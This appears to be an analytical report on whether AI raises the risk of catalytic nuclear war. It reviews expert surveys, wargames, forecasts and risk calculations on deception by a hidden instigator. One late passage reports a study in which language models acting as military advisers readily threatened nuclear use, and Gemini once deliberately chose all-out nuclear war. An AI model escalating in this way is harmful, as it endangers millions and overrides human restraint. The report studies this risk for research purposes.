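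The two armed forces also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that such arrangements could make relations more stable than personal diplomacy alone (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In mid-November, however, disagreements within the American administration were slowing the memorandum, according to South China Morning Post sources cited by Tserkovny (2026).

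It is unclear whether the AI channel works yet. In October, CCTV quoted Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society as saying he understood it was already operating. A month later, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) still described an alert channel as something a new dialogue in Shenzhen would create. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how Trump and Xi's Shenzhen agreement on human involvement in military action will work. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

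Lonergan regards these arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate, because they don't limit weapons or provide for verification. She thinks they might reduce accidental and inadvertent escalation. They could also help thwart an instigator if officials used the channel to ask about an unexplained attack before responding. But officials would think to use an AI channel only if the incident looked like an AI problem, and a cyberattack with forged traces might not.

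The channel could cover incidents like the false report about the Chinese ship. CCTV used that report as a warning about the American military's rush to adopt AI. CCTV called the ship an ordinary merchant vessel and did not mention that it was Chinese, which may have helped keep public anger down shortly after the Washington summit.

### How the region differs from South Asia

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and each would have less than ten minutes' warning of a missile attack from the other. In East Asia, most of the governments with the least warning time can't launch nuclear weapons. A North Korean missile passed over northern Japan within ten minutes of its launch in August 2017, but a nuclear response would have been up to the American president. North Korea is the exception, because it has nuclear weapons and would have only minutes to judge a strike from the South. Long-range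 missiles take about half an hour to travel between China and the United States, but China may end up with less time to decide, since the Pentagon reports that China is moving towards launch on warning.

Alliances in East Asia make deception harder, but they could also draw more countries into a war. The United States, Japan and South Korea have shared warning data on North Korean missiles in real time since December 2023, so a faked attack that appeared on only one country's radar would look suspicious. But a false warning that got into the shared system could reach all three governments at once. Neither India nor Pakistan has a nuclear-armed ally that is obliged to fight for it, so a war between them is less likely to bring in other nuclear powers.

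American officials could telephone both India and Pakistan during their crises, but no more powerful country could do the same in a crisis between the United States and China. The two countries have had a defence hotline since 2008, but China's defence minister refused an American call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. North Korea stopped answering its lines to South Korea two months later. India and Pakistan, by contrast, agreed their 2025 ceasefire by telephone.

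## What expert judgement, scenarios and human wargames show

There is no confirmed case in South Asia or East Asia of someone trying to start a nuclear war between two other states. To study how such an attempt might go, researchers have had to write scenarios, survey experts or run wargames, in which people make decisions in an invented crisis. A scenario can show that a sequence of events is conceivable, a survey can show what informed people believe, and a wargame can show how particular players acted under set conditions. None of these methods measures real-world frequencies, such as how many instigators would try in a decade or what share of their attempts would end in war.

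### Scenarios

One coherent scenario is enough to rebut the claim that something could not happen, and it gives critics something specific to criticise. Extra detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8^10). A reader who finds every step plausible may still think the outcome is probable. It would also be a mistake to conclude from one scenario's low probability that the war itself is unlikely, because the same war could start in many other ways.

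### What experts believe

Onderco and Zutt (2021), in *Emerging technology and nuclear security*, surveyed 85 experts and interviewed 14 decision-makers. They concluded that emerging technologies increase nuclear risk and destabilise deterrence, but could also create new opportunities for disarmament. VCDNP's *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security*, a summary of their October 2020 talk at a disarmament centre in Vienna, gives more detail on AI, cyber capabilities and hypersonic weapons. The vast majority of the experts called all three destabilising, and hypersonic weapons ranked as the most disruptive. The summary gives the number of experts as 427, not 85, without explaining the difference. If 427 people were invited, about one in five answered.

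According to a commentary from the European Leadership Network, a London-based think tank, experts gave such rankings because they worried about the speed of hypersonic missiles and uncertainty about their warheads, and about cyber interference with early-warning systems that conventional and nuclear forces share. An instigator could exploit either problem. But experts who believe AI is destabilising may not expect anyone to use it to set two other states against each other.

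More recent surveys are larger or ask about AI more directly. Open Nuclear Network (2024) surveyed 110 experts on nuclear risk and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The forecasters are a sensible check on the experts, but neither group has practice at predicting nuclear wars. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reported the views of 111 national security professionals. According to the institute's accompanying announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of them thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe, which covers far more than nuclear war, had reached or passed what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

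NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, for which researchers interviewed 32 experts, raises the concern closest to catalytic escalation. The study began with a worry among NTI's scientific advisers that a human in the loop may not be enough if AI makes that person's information unreliable. Informed people therefore take the second and third links seriously, but their views, like the conclusions of RAND's 2017 workshops, are supported only by argument.

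Inkstick's *When Emerging Technology and Nuclear Weapons Collide* objects that alarming articles frighten experts, whose survey answers then become evidence for more alarming articles. A larger survey wouldn't help much. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.2, averaging the answers of 85 experts is only as good as averaging those of about five independent ones (85 / (1 + 84 × 0.2) = 4.8). Experts may instead agree because the danger is real, but a survey can't distinguish that from a shared mistake, so researchers also need to see what people do when they have to decide.

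### Autonomous weapons in East Asia

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND ran a wargame between China and the United States and its allies, all with many autonomous weapons. RAND's summary doesn't give the number of players. The analyst Junichi Fukuda recounts the game move by move for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Tokyo.

In the game, China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser. China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The move bewildered the American players, who saw no point in it, and the blockade failed. China next used submarines against shipping and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States began hunting the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.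 Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine in return, causing the first deaths. China then fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which withdrew with some damage and casualties. The American players said that they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

RAND concluded from its wargame that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It also suggested that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, as was mostly true of the American and Japanese side. On the Chinese side, machines made many decisions and people were aboard the ships and submarines. The suggestion is plausible, but a single game can't establish it, because the two sides also had different aims, forces and players.

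The single destroyer is the most interesting part of the game for catalytic escalation because one side couldn't work out what it meant, even though its opponent really had ordered it. Officers who have grown used to strange moves by a rival's machines might also blame those machines for a strange move by a third party. The game didn't test this, because every attack came from the side that appeared to have made it.

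### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a much larger set of games, with 580 players in 115 teams. The players included officials, officers, academics and students, and 71 per cent were American. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In a second, more violent scenario, the neighbour invaded, and players learned that it was considering a nuclear first strike. Together, the scenarios took about three hours.

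The researchers randomly varied whether a team had a cyberweapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for a time, and whether it learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against it. The table shows how often teams in each group put their nuclear forces on alert in the milder scenario and used nuclear weapons in the more violent one.

| Team's position | Nuclear alert, milder scenario | Nuclear use, violent scenario |
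|---|---|---|
| Has the cyberweapon, not exposed to one | 41% | 21% |
| Has the cyberweapon and is exposed to one | 38% | 11% |
| Exposed only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

If the researchers divided the teams about evenly, 21 per cent is roughly six teams and 11 per cent is three. That would mean nine teams with the cyberweapon used nuclear weapons and none without it did, which would rarely happen by chance, though the difference between six and three teams could easily be due to chance.

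Vulnerability mostly made players cautious. Several wrote that they had held back because they doubted their own nuclear weapons would work. Confidence in the cyberweapon was more dangerous. Teams that had it tended to believe it would succeed, although their instructions described its effects and those of the neighbour's weapon as equally uncertain, and many combined it with air or naval attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without such a weapon still included one in their plans for the violent scenario. Some vulnerable teams also gave launch authority to junior commanders or machines, as Schneider described in her account of these wargames.

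This counts against part of Johnson's argument. He expects leaders who feel they lack vital information to abandon caution and strike first, but in these games teams that were in doubt usually showed restraint. An instigator might therefore do better to make a government falsely certain than to confuse it, for instance by persuading B that it had found a way to disable A's missiles. The games are also mildly reassuring about the fifth link, since only 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons even after an invasion and a nuclear threat. But each team wrote its plan without facing a live opponent or seeing how the other side would respond, so the games could not test whether two governments would frighten each other into war.

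### Losing a drone or losing a crew

The finding that states retaliate less for a lost drone than for a lost crew comes from seven games with 28 players, nearly all of them military personnel. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) randomly assigned the players to teams of three to five and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after an invented country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. The aircraft was a Predator drone in four games, and in the other three it was a similar plane with four people aboard, all of whom died.

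None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, but all three teams that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams that chose to strike were the three that lost a crew. The discussions also differed. One player on a drone team suggested sending the other country a bill, while an army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off."

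Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 military officers about a similar situation. They too preferred a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Two real events fit this pattern. Russia publicly ignored Turkey's shooting down of a Russian drone in October 2015, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later.

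These results concern the fourth link. They suggest that an instigator who framed A for destroying one of B's drones would probably not get the escalation it wanted. A second attempt might work better, because one of the drone teams threatened to use force if another drone was destroyed. But all the players knew who had fired the missile, so the games can't show how doubt about the culprit would change the response.

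### A weapon that goes wrong

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame about a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The players were 214 national security experts, in 48 teams that advised the American president. Each team first learned whether a new AI-enabled weapon was accurate and whether its crew was well trained, then recommended how to use it. The president used the weapon regardless of the advice, and it misfired and killed Chinese militiamen. The team then planned its next move against a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

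China's attitude affected what the experts chose, while the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. But each comparison had only about 24 teams per side, so the researchers could reliably detect only very large differences, of about 40 percentage points for an action that half the teams would otherwise choose. If the effect of China's attitude holds more widely, an instigator would gain most by making the rival look aggressive.

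The researchers also had three language models simulate the same teams. The rate at which the models chose an action matched the experts' rate for 16 of the 21 possible actions with GPT-3.5, 10 with GPT-4 and 9 with GPT-4o. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and the researchers say the players' discussions had a "farcical harmony". These are old models, and newer ones may imitate people better. But a simulated cabinet whose members never really disagree is a poor way to test whether someone in a human cabinet would object to a forgery.

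The misfire resembles the hijacked drone in the earlier example of A and B, but the players were in A's position and knew that their own weapon had done something nobody intended. A test of the catalytic claim would need players in B's position, who see only that a rival's weapon has killed their people. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* notes that the game also had no nuclear options.

### Newer games

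Recent games have mostly examined how AI performs as a player or adviser. In *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University, a team playing China faced an American security council made up of people in one game and of AI in another. The AI council signalled that it wanted to avoid confrontation, and the China team attacked the Taiwanese-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu. The China team backed down against the human council, which seemed readier to fight. This is a warning about advice to wait for better evidence, because a real enemy may take waiting for weakness, even though waiting protects a government from forged evidence.

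NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (June 2026) describes a game in which people playing NATO faced an AI playing Russia in the Arctic. The game tested whether the AI could pursue consistent aims over several turns and behave in ways that specialists found realistic. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* cites a tabletop exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology on AI in nuclear command systems, and calls for many more experimental games with human players.

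None of the four games by RAND, Schneider, Lin-Greenberg, Lamparth and their colleagues included a hidden instigator, and the descriptions of newer games don't mention one. The central claim about catalytic escalation, that a concealed third party could get two nuclear-armed states to fight, therefore remains untested with human players, though governments may have tested it in private. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* describes the American government's wargames as opaque, so outsiders might never learn of such a game.

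### How far to trust a game

The most common objection to wargames is that players face no real consequences for their decisions, even for starting a nuclear war. Lin-Greenberg accepts that this may make players more willing to take risks, but replies that military players know they may one day face something similar and generally take games seriously. Schelling, who planned many games for the American government, found that players came to see the situation as "either real or as one that could be real".

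The low stakes of wargames weaken some conclusions more than others. If they make every team somewhat more willing to use force, the games will overstate how often force is used, but the difference between teams that lost a drone and teams that lost a crew may still be about right. Low stakes could even strengthen a finding of restraint. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, argue that games give players a strong bias towards action that real decision-makers don't share. If so, the 9 per cent rate of nuclear use in Schneider's games is probably too high. But players may also hold back to look responsible in front of colleagues, which might matter less to a leader who expects missiles within minutes.

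Small samples are a problem for most of this research. League and Dawson, who work at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, say that most wargames described as analytic have inadequate statistics and too few control groups. To address the problem of small samples, Lin-Greenberg used the games to learn how people reasoned and a larger survey to check the outcome. Combining methods is wise because their results can differ. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compared a survey experiment with a wargame on the effect of nuclear weapons designed for more limited uses. These weapons seemed to make escalation more likely in the survey, but the effect was smaller in the wargame.

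Game designers can also lead players to a result through the scenarios and instructions they write. In the violent scenario of Schneider's games, players read that the enemy was considering a nuclear first strike, which encourages them to think about destroying its weapons. In a few games that League and Dawson ran with AI players, the players avoided war until one side was given the explicit aim of settling a border dispute on its own terms. Random assignment partly addresses this problem, since every group in an experiment reads the same leading text. This protects the comparison between groups but doesn't show how the players would have behaved in a different scenario.

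A game's results also depend on who plays. The China team that attacked Kinmen and Matsu was made up of Americans, and NSI warns that they may have assumed Chinese leaders think as they do. Schneider and colleagues held some of their games in Thailand, Norway and Argentina, which helps a little. A game about India and Pakistan would need Indian and Pakistani players, preferably people who have advised their governments in a crisis.

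### A game with a hidden instigator

A test of the catalytic claim could put two cabinets of five players in charge of states A and B, with a third team of three in another room. The cabinets would know that the organisers might be running any of several situations, but wouldn't know that a third team existed. They could telephone each other, ask for more intelligence or do nothing, and their instructions wouldn't tell them to win.

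The third team would choose when to strike and whom to frame, for example by disabling B's radars and leaving traces that led to A. The organisers would decide at random how good the false evidence was. If the third team controlled the quality, a clever team would produce better evidence and also time its attack better, and nobody could tell which had affected the outcome. Weak evidence might be an anonymous video containing an error that a careful analyst could find. Strong evidence might be several agreeing sources, including traces of A's real software.

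Some games would need to have no attack, because cabinets in a crisis sometimes use force without being tricked. In others, A would actually have carried out the attack, so that the results also reflected the downside of waiting that NSI's players exposed.

The organisers would mainly measure the time between the attack and B's first order to use force. Three hours of play might represent ten days, with evidence that clears A arriving on the seventh day, about as long as American officials took to doubt Iraq's involvement in Solar Sunrise. The organisers would count how many cabinets had used force by then. They would record a cabinet still waiting at the end as having waited at least ten days, since its later decision would be unknown. In half the games, they would also ask each player privately, at intervals, how likely it was that A was responsible, so that they could distinguish believing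 the forgery from acting on it. They would not ask this in the other half because the question might make players suspicious.

Such a test would be large but feasible. Suppose 10 per cent of cabinets use force after weak evidence and 30 per cent after strong evidence. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the organisers would need about 62 games of each kind, or 124 in all. With 13 players in each, that makes 1,612 people, nearly three times as many as Schneider and colleagues recruited. A cheaper version would run a few full games to see what deceptions the third teams invented, then show the best deceptions to 124 single cabinets facing a scripted rival. The main test would then take about 620 players, though they couldn't negotiate with a live opponent. Each further condition, such as games without an attack, would need another 62 cabinets. A typical official wargame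 costs between hundreds of thousands and millions of dollars, according to CSIS, so the organisers would probably have to use universities and staff colleges, as Schneider's team often did.

If strong evidence led many more cabinets to use force before the seventh day, Johnson's case would gain its first direct experimental support. If it convinced players that A was guilty but they still waited or telephoned, the result would favour the sceptics. The quality of the evidence is also a proxy for much of what AI might add. If cabinets reacted the same way to crude and excellent forgeries, better forging tools would matter little, whether the forgeries usually fooled them or rarely did. The game could not show how often anyone would attempt such a deception, because the organisers would appoint the instigator.

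## How much risk does AI add?

Nobody knows how often an instigator would try to start a catalytic nuclear war, so nobody can calculate how much AI adds to the risk of one. A calculation with invented numbers can still show how Johnson and the sceptics could both be right. AI could make such a war much easier to cause while adding little to the overall risk of nuclear war.

### An eightfold rise that stays small

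Suppose two nuclear-armed states are in a serious crisis. The table gives an invented chance for each of the five links, and then the chances if AI doubles the first three.

| Link | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| An instigator makes a serious attempt | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| The deception reaches decision-makers | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| They blame the wrong state and stay mistaken | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| They use force | 0.2 | 0.2 |
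| The fighting becomes nuclear | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All five | 1 in 100,000 | 8 in 100,000 |

The three doublings multiply together, so the catalytic risk rises eightfold, from 1 to 8 in 100,000 per crisis. If all other routes to nuclear war add up to 100 in 100,000, which is again an assumption without evidence, the total risk rises from 101 to 108 in 100,000, or about 7 per cent. The total rises so little because the catalytic route, even with AI, is less than a tenth as large as the other routes combined. Johnson could fairly stress the eightfold rise in catalytic risk, and a sceptic could fairly stress the 7 per cent rise in total risk.

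AI would add as much risk by making the other routes to nuclear war 7 per cent more dangerous as it would through catalytic plots. Many of the dangers in earlier sections, such as tracking systems that nearly work or a chatbot's mistake about a ship, can arise without an instigator. Better early warning might instead reduce the risk from those routes by more than the plots add. The description "marginal" also depends heavily on the assumption that the other routes carry a combined risk of 1 in 1,000. If that risk were only 1 in 10,000, the risk of catalytic war with AI would be 80 per cent as large.

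### Where the calculation breaks down

The table uses averages, which hide how risky the worst crises are. Suppose that in one crisis in ten, mutual fear makes each of the last four links three times as likely as in the table, and that in the other nine they are slightly less likely, so that each link's average probability stays the same. The risk in the tense crisis is then 81 times the figure in the table (3⁴). Across all ten crises, the average risk without AI rises from 1 to about 8.4 in 100,000, and the tense crisis accounts for 96 per cent of it. Links that become more likely together can therefore raise the average risk as much as all of AI's effects in the table.

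AI might increase the risk by a smaller factor in that tense crisis. A deception that already has a 60 per cent chance of reaching leaders can't become twice as likely to reach them, so the risk would rise at most 6.7-fold instead of eightfold. Leaders who already expect an attack may also believe a crude fake, so a better one would make less difference.

The table also allows for only one attempt per crisis, which may be wrong if AI makes attempts easy. In the "with AI" column, each attempt has a 1 in 1,250 chance of causing nuclear war. Ten independent attempts in the same crisis would raise the chance to about 8 in 1,000, eight times the assumed risk from all other routes, and AI's contribution would no longer be marginal. But the attempts would probably not be independent, because a check that catches one fake may catch others like it, and officials who have just exposed a forgery will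 be more suspicious of the next. There would also be few attempts if the sceptics are right that few instigators have a good motive.

AI could also help the people who check. If better checking halved the second and third links after forgers had doubled them, only the rise in attempts would remain, and the risk would be 2 in 100,000. If checking cut each of those doubled links to a quarter, the risk would fall to 0.5 in 100,000, half the risk without AI. But checking helps only if it finishes before leaders act, and tracing an attack can take days to years. Checking may therefore help least in fast, tense crises, which carry most of the risk.

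### Two models of how small wars spread

The study by Kempkey and colleagues contains the most developed published formulas for a related risk. Their Model A follows a small war that draws in great powers:

P(GPC | NGPC) = R_NGPC × R_inv × R_esc × (1 − R_de)

GPC stands for great-power conflict and NGPC for non-great-power conflict, which includes civil and proxy wars. R_NGPC is how often such wars occur, and R_inv is the chance that great powers join on opposing sides. R_esc is the chance that their involvement escalates towards a direct fight, and R_de is the chance that diplomacy or restraint prevents one. The formula multiplies by how often smaller wars begin, so its result makes more sense as a frequency of great-power wars, although the left-hand side looks like the chance of a great-power war once a smaller war has begun.

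Kempkey and colleagues offer historical figures for some of the terms. In one study of 58 cases, a great power's commitment to defend an ally failed to stop an adversary from escalating 41.4 per cent of the time. If there were 40 proxy wars with the superpowers on opposing sides, and each had carried a 7 per cent chance of direct war, the chance of avoiding direct war altogether would have been only about 5 per cent. The superpowers did avoid it, so the chance per proxy war was probably lower than 7 per cent. With R_esc at 41.4 per cent, this means crisis management probably worked more than four times in five. That may overstate its success, because an adversary that escalates against an ally is not yet fighting the ally's patron.

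Model B describes how many small wars might gradually worsen relations between great powers:

P(GPC | NGPC) = E_inst × R_crisis × R_c→g

R_crisis is how often great powers have crises, R_c→g is the chance that a crisis becomes a war, and E_inst is a multiplier for the instability that smaller wars cause. A multiplier of 1 means smaller wars don't change the risk of great-power war, and 1.2 means they raise it by a fifth. Kempkey and colleagues assess only this multiplier and take the other two terms as given. They judge three routes as follows.

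| Route to great-power war | Expected change as AI advances |
|---|---|
| Proxy wars and alliances draw in great powers (Model A) | Involvement and escalation likely to rise; de-escalation somewhat likely to weaken |
| Small wars damage trust, alliances and information (Model B) | Instability likely to rise; small wars somewhat likely to become more frequent |
| Small wars serve as testing grounds for military AI (Model B) | Instability and the number of small wars somewhat likely to rise; de-escalation somewhat likely to weaken |

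The verdicts for the near term are generally given with one step less confidence. The verdicts don't include the size of the increase, so "likely to rise" could mean 1 per cent or 1,000 per cent, though the study says the increase may be small for proxy wars. All the verdicts assume that smaller states and armed groups get capable AI. The study also doesn't model how the routes might reinforce each other, an omission that could offset the double counting it warns about.

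Neither formula has a term for an instigator. In Model A, a plot could work by starting a small war, pushing great powers already involved in one towards a clash, or spoiling their efforts to calm it. The study comes closest to discussing such plots in a passage on deepfakes, which it says can manufacture provocations, obscure who is responsible and shorten the time for decisions. Poor information and shorter decision times also affect several terms in both models, and would probably raise the probability of several of the five links together.

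A third formula in the study, for terrorism, fits a catalytic plot more closely. It multiplies the rate of attempts by their success rate and the severity of the harm. Kempkey and colleagues think AI-assisted planning is likely to raise both rates, although attackers would still face physical obstacles. A group that only had to deceive people would face fewer of these obstacles, so this gives some support to the idea that AI makes catalytic attempts more common. But planning a bombing takes different skills from persuading a government to blame the wrong enemy.

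### Forecasts of nuclear catastrophe

Catalytic war looks marginal because of the invented figure of 1 in 1,000 for all other routes, which can be compared with informed forecasts. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey of experts and superforecasters mentioned in the last section, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with Open Nuclear Network. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median was 5 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent.

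Spread evenly over 21 years, a 5 per cent chance is about 1 in 410 a year and a 1 per cent chance is about 1 in 2,100. If the world had one serious nuclear crisis a year, the invented figure of 1 in 1,000 would fall between these two rates. The comparison is rough, because the forecasts cover every route to nuclear war, including catalytic war, but leave out smaller nuclear wars. Including the smaller wars would raise the baseline and make the catalytic share look even smaller.

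Williams and colleagues asked a question fairly close to catalytic war, which was how likely it was that, before 2030, a state would launch nuclear weapons because it wrongly believed it was under attack. The median expert put this at 1.3 per cent and the median superforecaster at 0.1 per cent. Instigators account for only part of either figure, because a faulty sensor could cause such a launch as well as a forged warning. The question also leaves out cases where a state really has been attacked and retaliates against the wrong enemy.

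Johnson sets a low bar when he compares deception with obtaining a bomb. In the same survey, the median expert saw a 1 per cent chance that a non-state group would acquire a nuclear weapon before 2030, and the median superforecaster saw a 0.3 per cent chance.

Another question was about a terrorist attack in India that killed at least 30 people and that India blamed on terrorists based in Pakistan. Experts thought this 60 per cent likely before 2030, and superforecasters 38 per cent. If it happened, the median expert would multiply their forecast of catastrophe by only 1.1, and the median superforecaster wouldn't change theirs. Part of the reason is that an event people already expect can't change their forecast much. Someone who held the experts' median views would see about 30 per cent more risk with an attack than without one. These answers suggest that participants saw strong barriers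 between blame and a large nuclear war, though only 42 experts and 14 superforecasters answered. The Pahalgam attack about a year later killed slightly fewer people than the question's threshold of 30.

The closest thing to a forecast of AI's own effect is a set of estimates of how much one policy would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Under this policy, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would jointly assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and suspend high-risk uses. The median expert expected a 20 per cent reduction, and the median superforecaster 7 per cent. Both groups expected larger reductions, of 25 and 15 per cent respectively, from a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. Such a network would also help against an instigator, because two deceived governments could compare what they knew.

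Other forecasts give little reason to trust any single number. In 2022, forecasters on the online prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35 per cent (*Russia-Ukraine Conflict*). *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* says estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war are largely intuitive and range from zero to certainty.

A newer exercise shows how these differences arise. For Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 experts attended workshops in 2024 on invented crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. The participants estimated the chance of moving from each stage to the next:

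1. Another 100 people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. It uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses one.
5. The adversary attacks an American state with nuclear weapons.

Giving each of the five steps a 10 per cent chance makes the chance of the whole sequence 1 in 100,000, while giving each step 1 per cent makes it 1 in 10 billion. For one of the Chinese crises, the participants' estimates of reaching the last stage differed by 20 orders of magnitude. The calculation with five links has the same weakness, because if each invented chance were three times too high, the result would be 243 times too high.

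### Which link each disagreement turns on

The table sets out the main disagreements and what researchers or governments could measure to narrow them.

| Link | What the camps disagree about | Useful measurement |
|---|---|---|
| An instigator tries | Whether AI gives reckless groups skills that only cautious governments had | Intelligence agencies' counts of attempts to set rivals against each other, including failures |
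| The deception reaches decision-makers | Whether AI helps forgers more than the staff who filter reports | Audits of how many false reports reach senior officials |
| They blame the wrong state | Whether leaders under pressure wait for evidence, and whether it comes in time | Timed investigations with planted evidence, where both sides have AI |
| They use force | Whether fear of losing a second strike, or haste, overcomes caution | Wargames with a hidden instigator, and records of what governments did after false alarms |
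| The fighting becomes nuclear | Whether fear of nuclear war keeps a small war small | Step-by-step forecasts, checked against the early stages of real crises |

Nuclear alerts are especially worth studying because, unlike nuclear wars, they have happened several times. Estimates from the Carnegie Endowment workshops implied a 40 to 45 per cent chance that an adversary's alert would come before 100 people had died. Kahn also feared that an ambiguous signal might set off an alert. Records of how often false signals led to alerts, and how often the other side then raised its own alert level, would show how far a forgery might escalate a crisis before anyone fired.

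AI advisers' influence on the last two links is harder to measure. In *AI Arms and Influence*, the models readily threatened to use nuclear weapons but seldom escalated to all-out nuclear war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident made its action more severe than it had chosen. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no method can yet verify whether an advanced model's military decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation.

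Better measurements of the later links would do little to narrow the estimate of overall risk while the number of attempts, the first link, remains unknown. Suppose the estimate for the number of attempts could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, and the estimate for each of the other four links by a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, the combined estimate could be wrong by a factor of about 160. Knowing the other four links perfectly would reduce that only to 100, but narrowing the error in the first link to a factor of 3 would reduce it to about 12. However, most of the evidence on attempts is secret.

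AI's relative effect may be easier to measure than the risk itself. The eightfold rise in the first table depends on how much AI changes each link, not on how likely each link was to begin with. An experiment comparing crude forgeries with AI-made ones could therefore estimate much of the change in the second and third links, even if nobody knew the chance of nuclear war. Researchers would still have to estimate how much AI increases the number of attempts, and they would need the absolute risk to say whether the total added risk was marginal.
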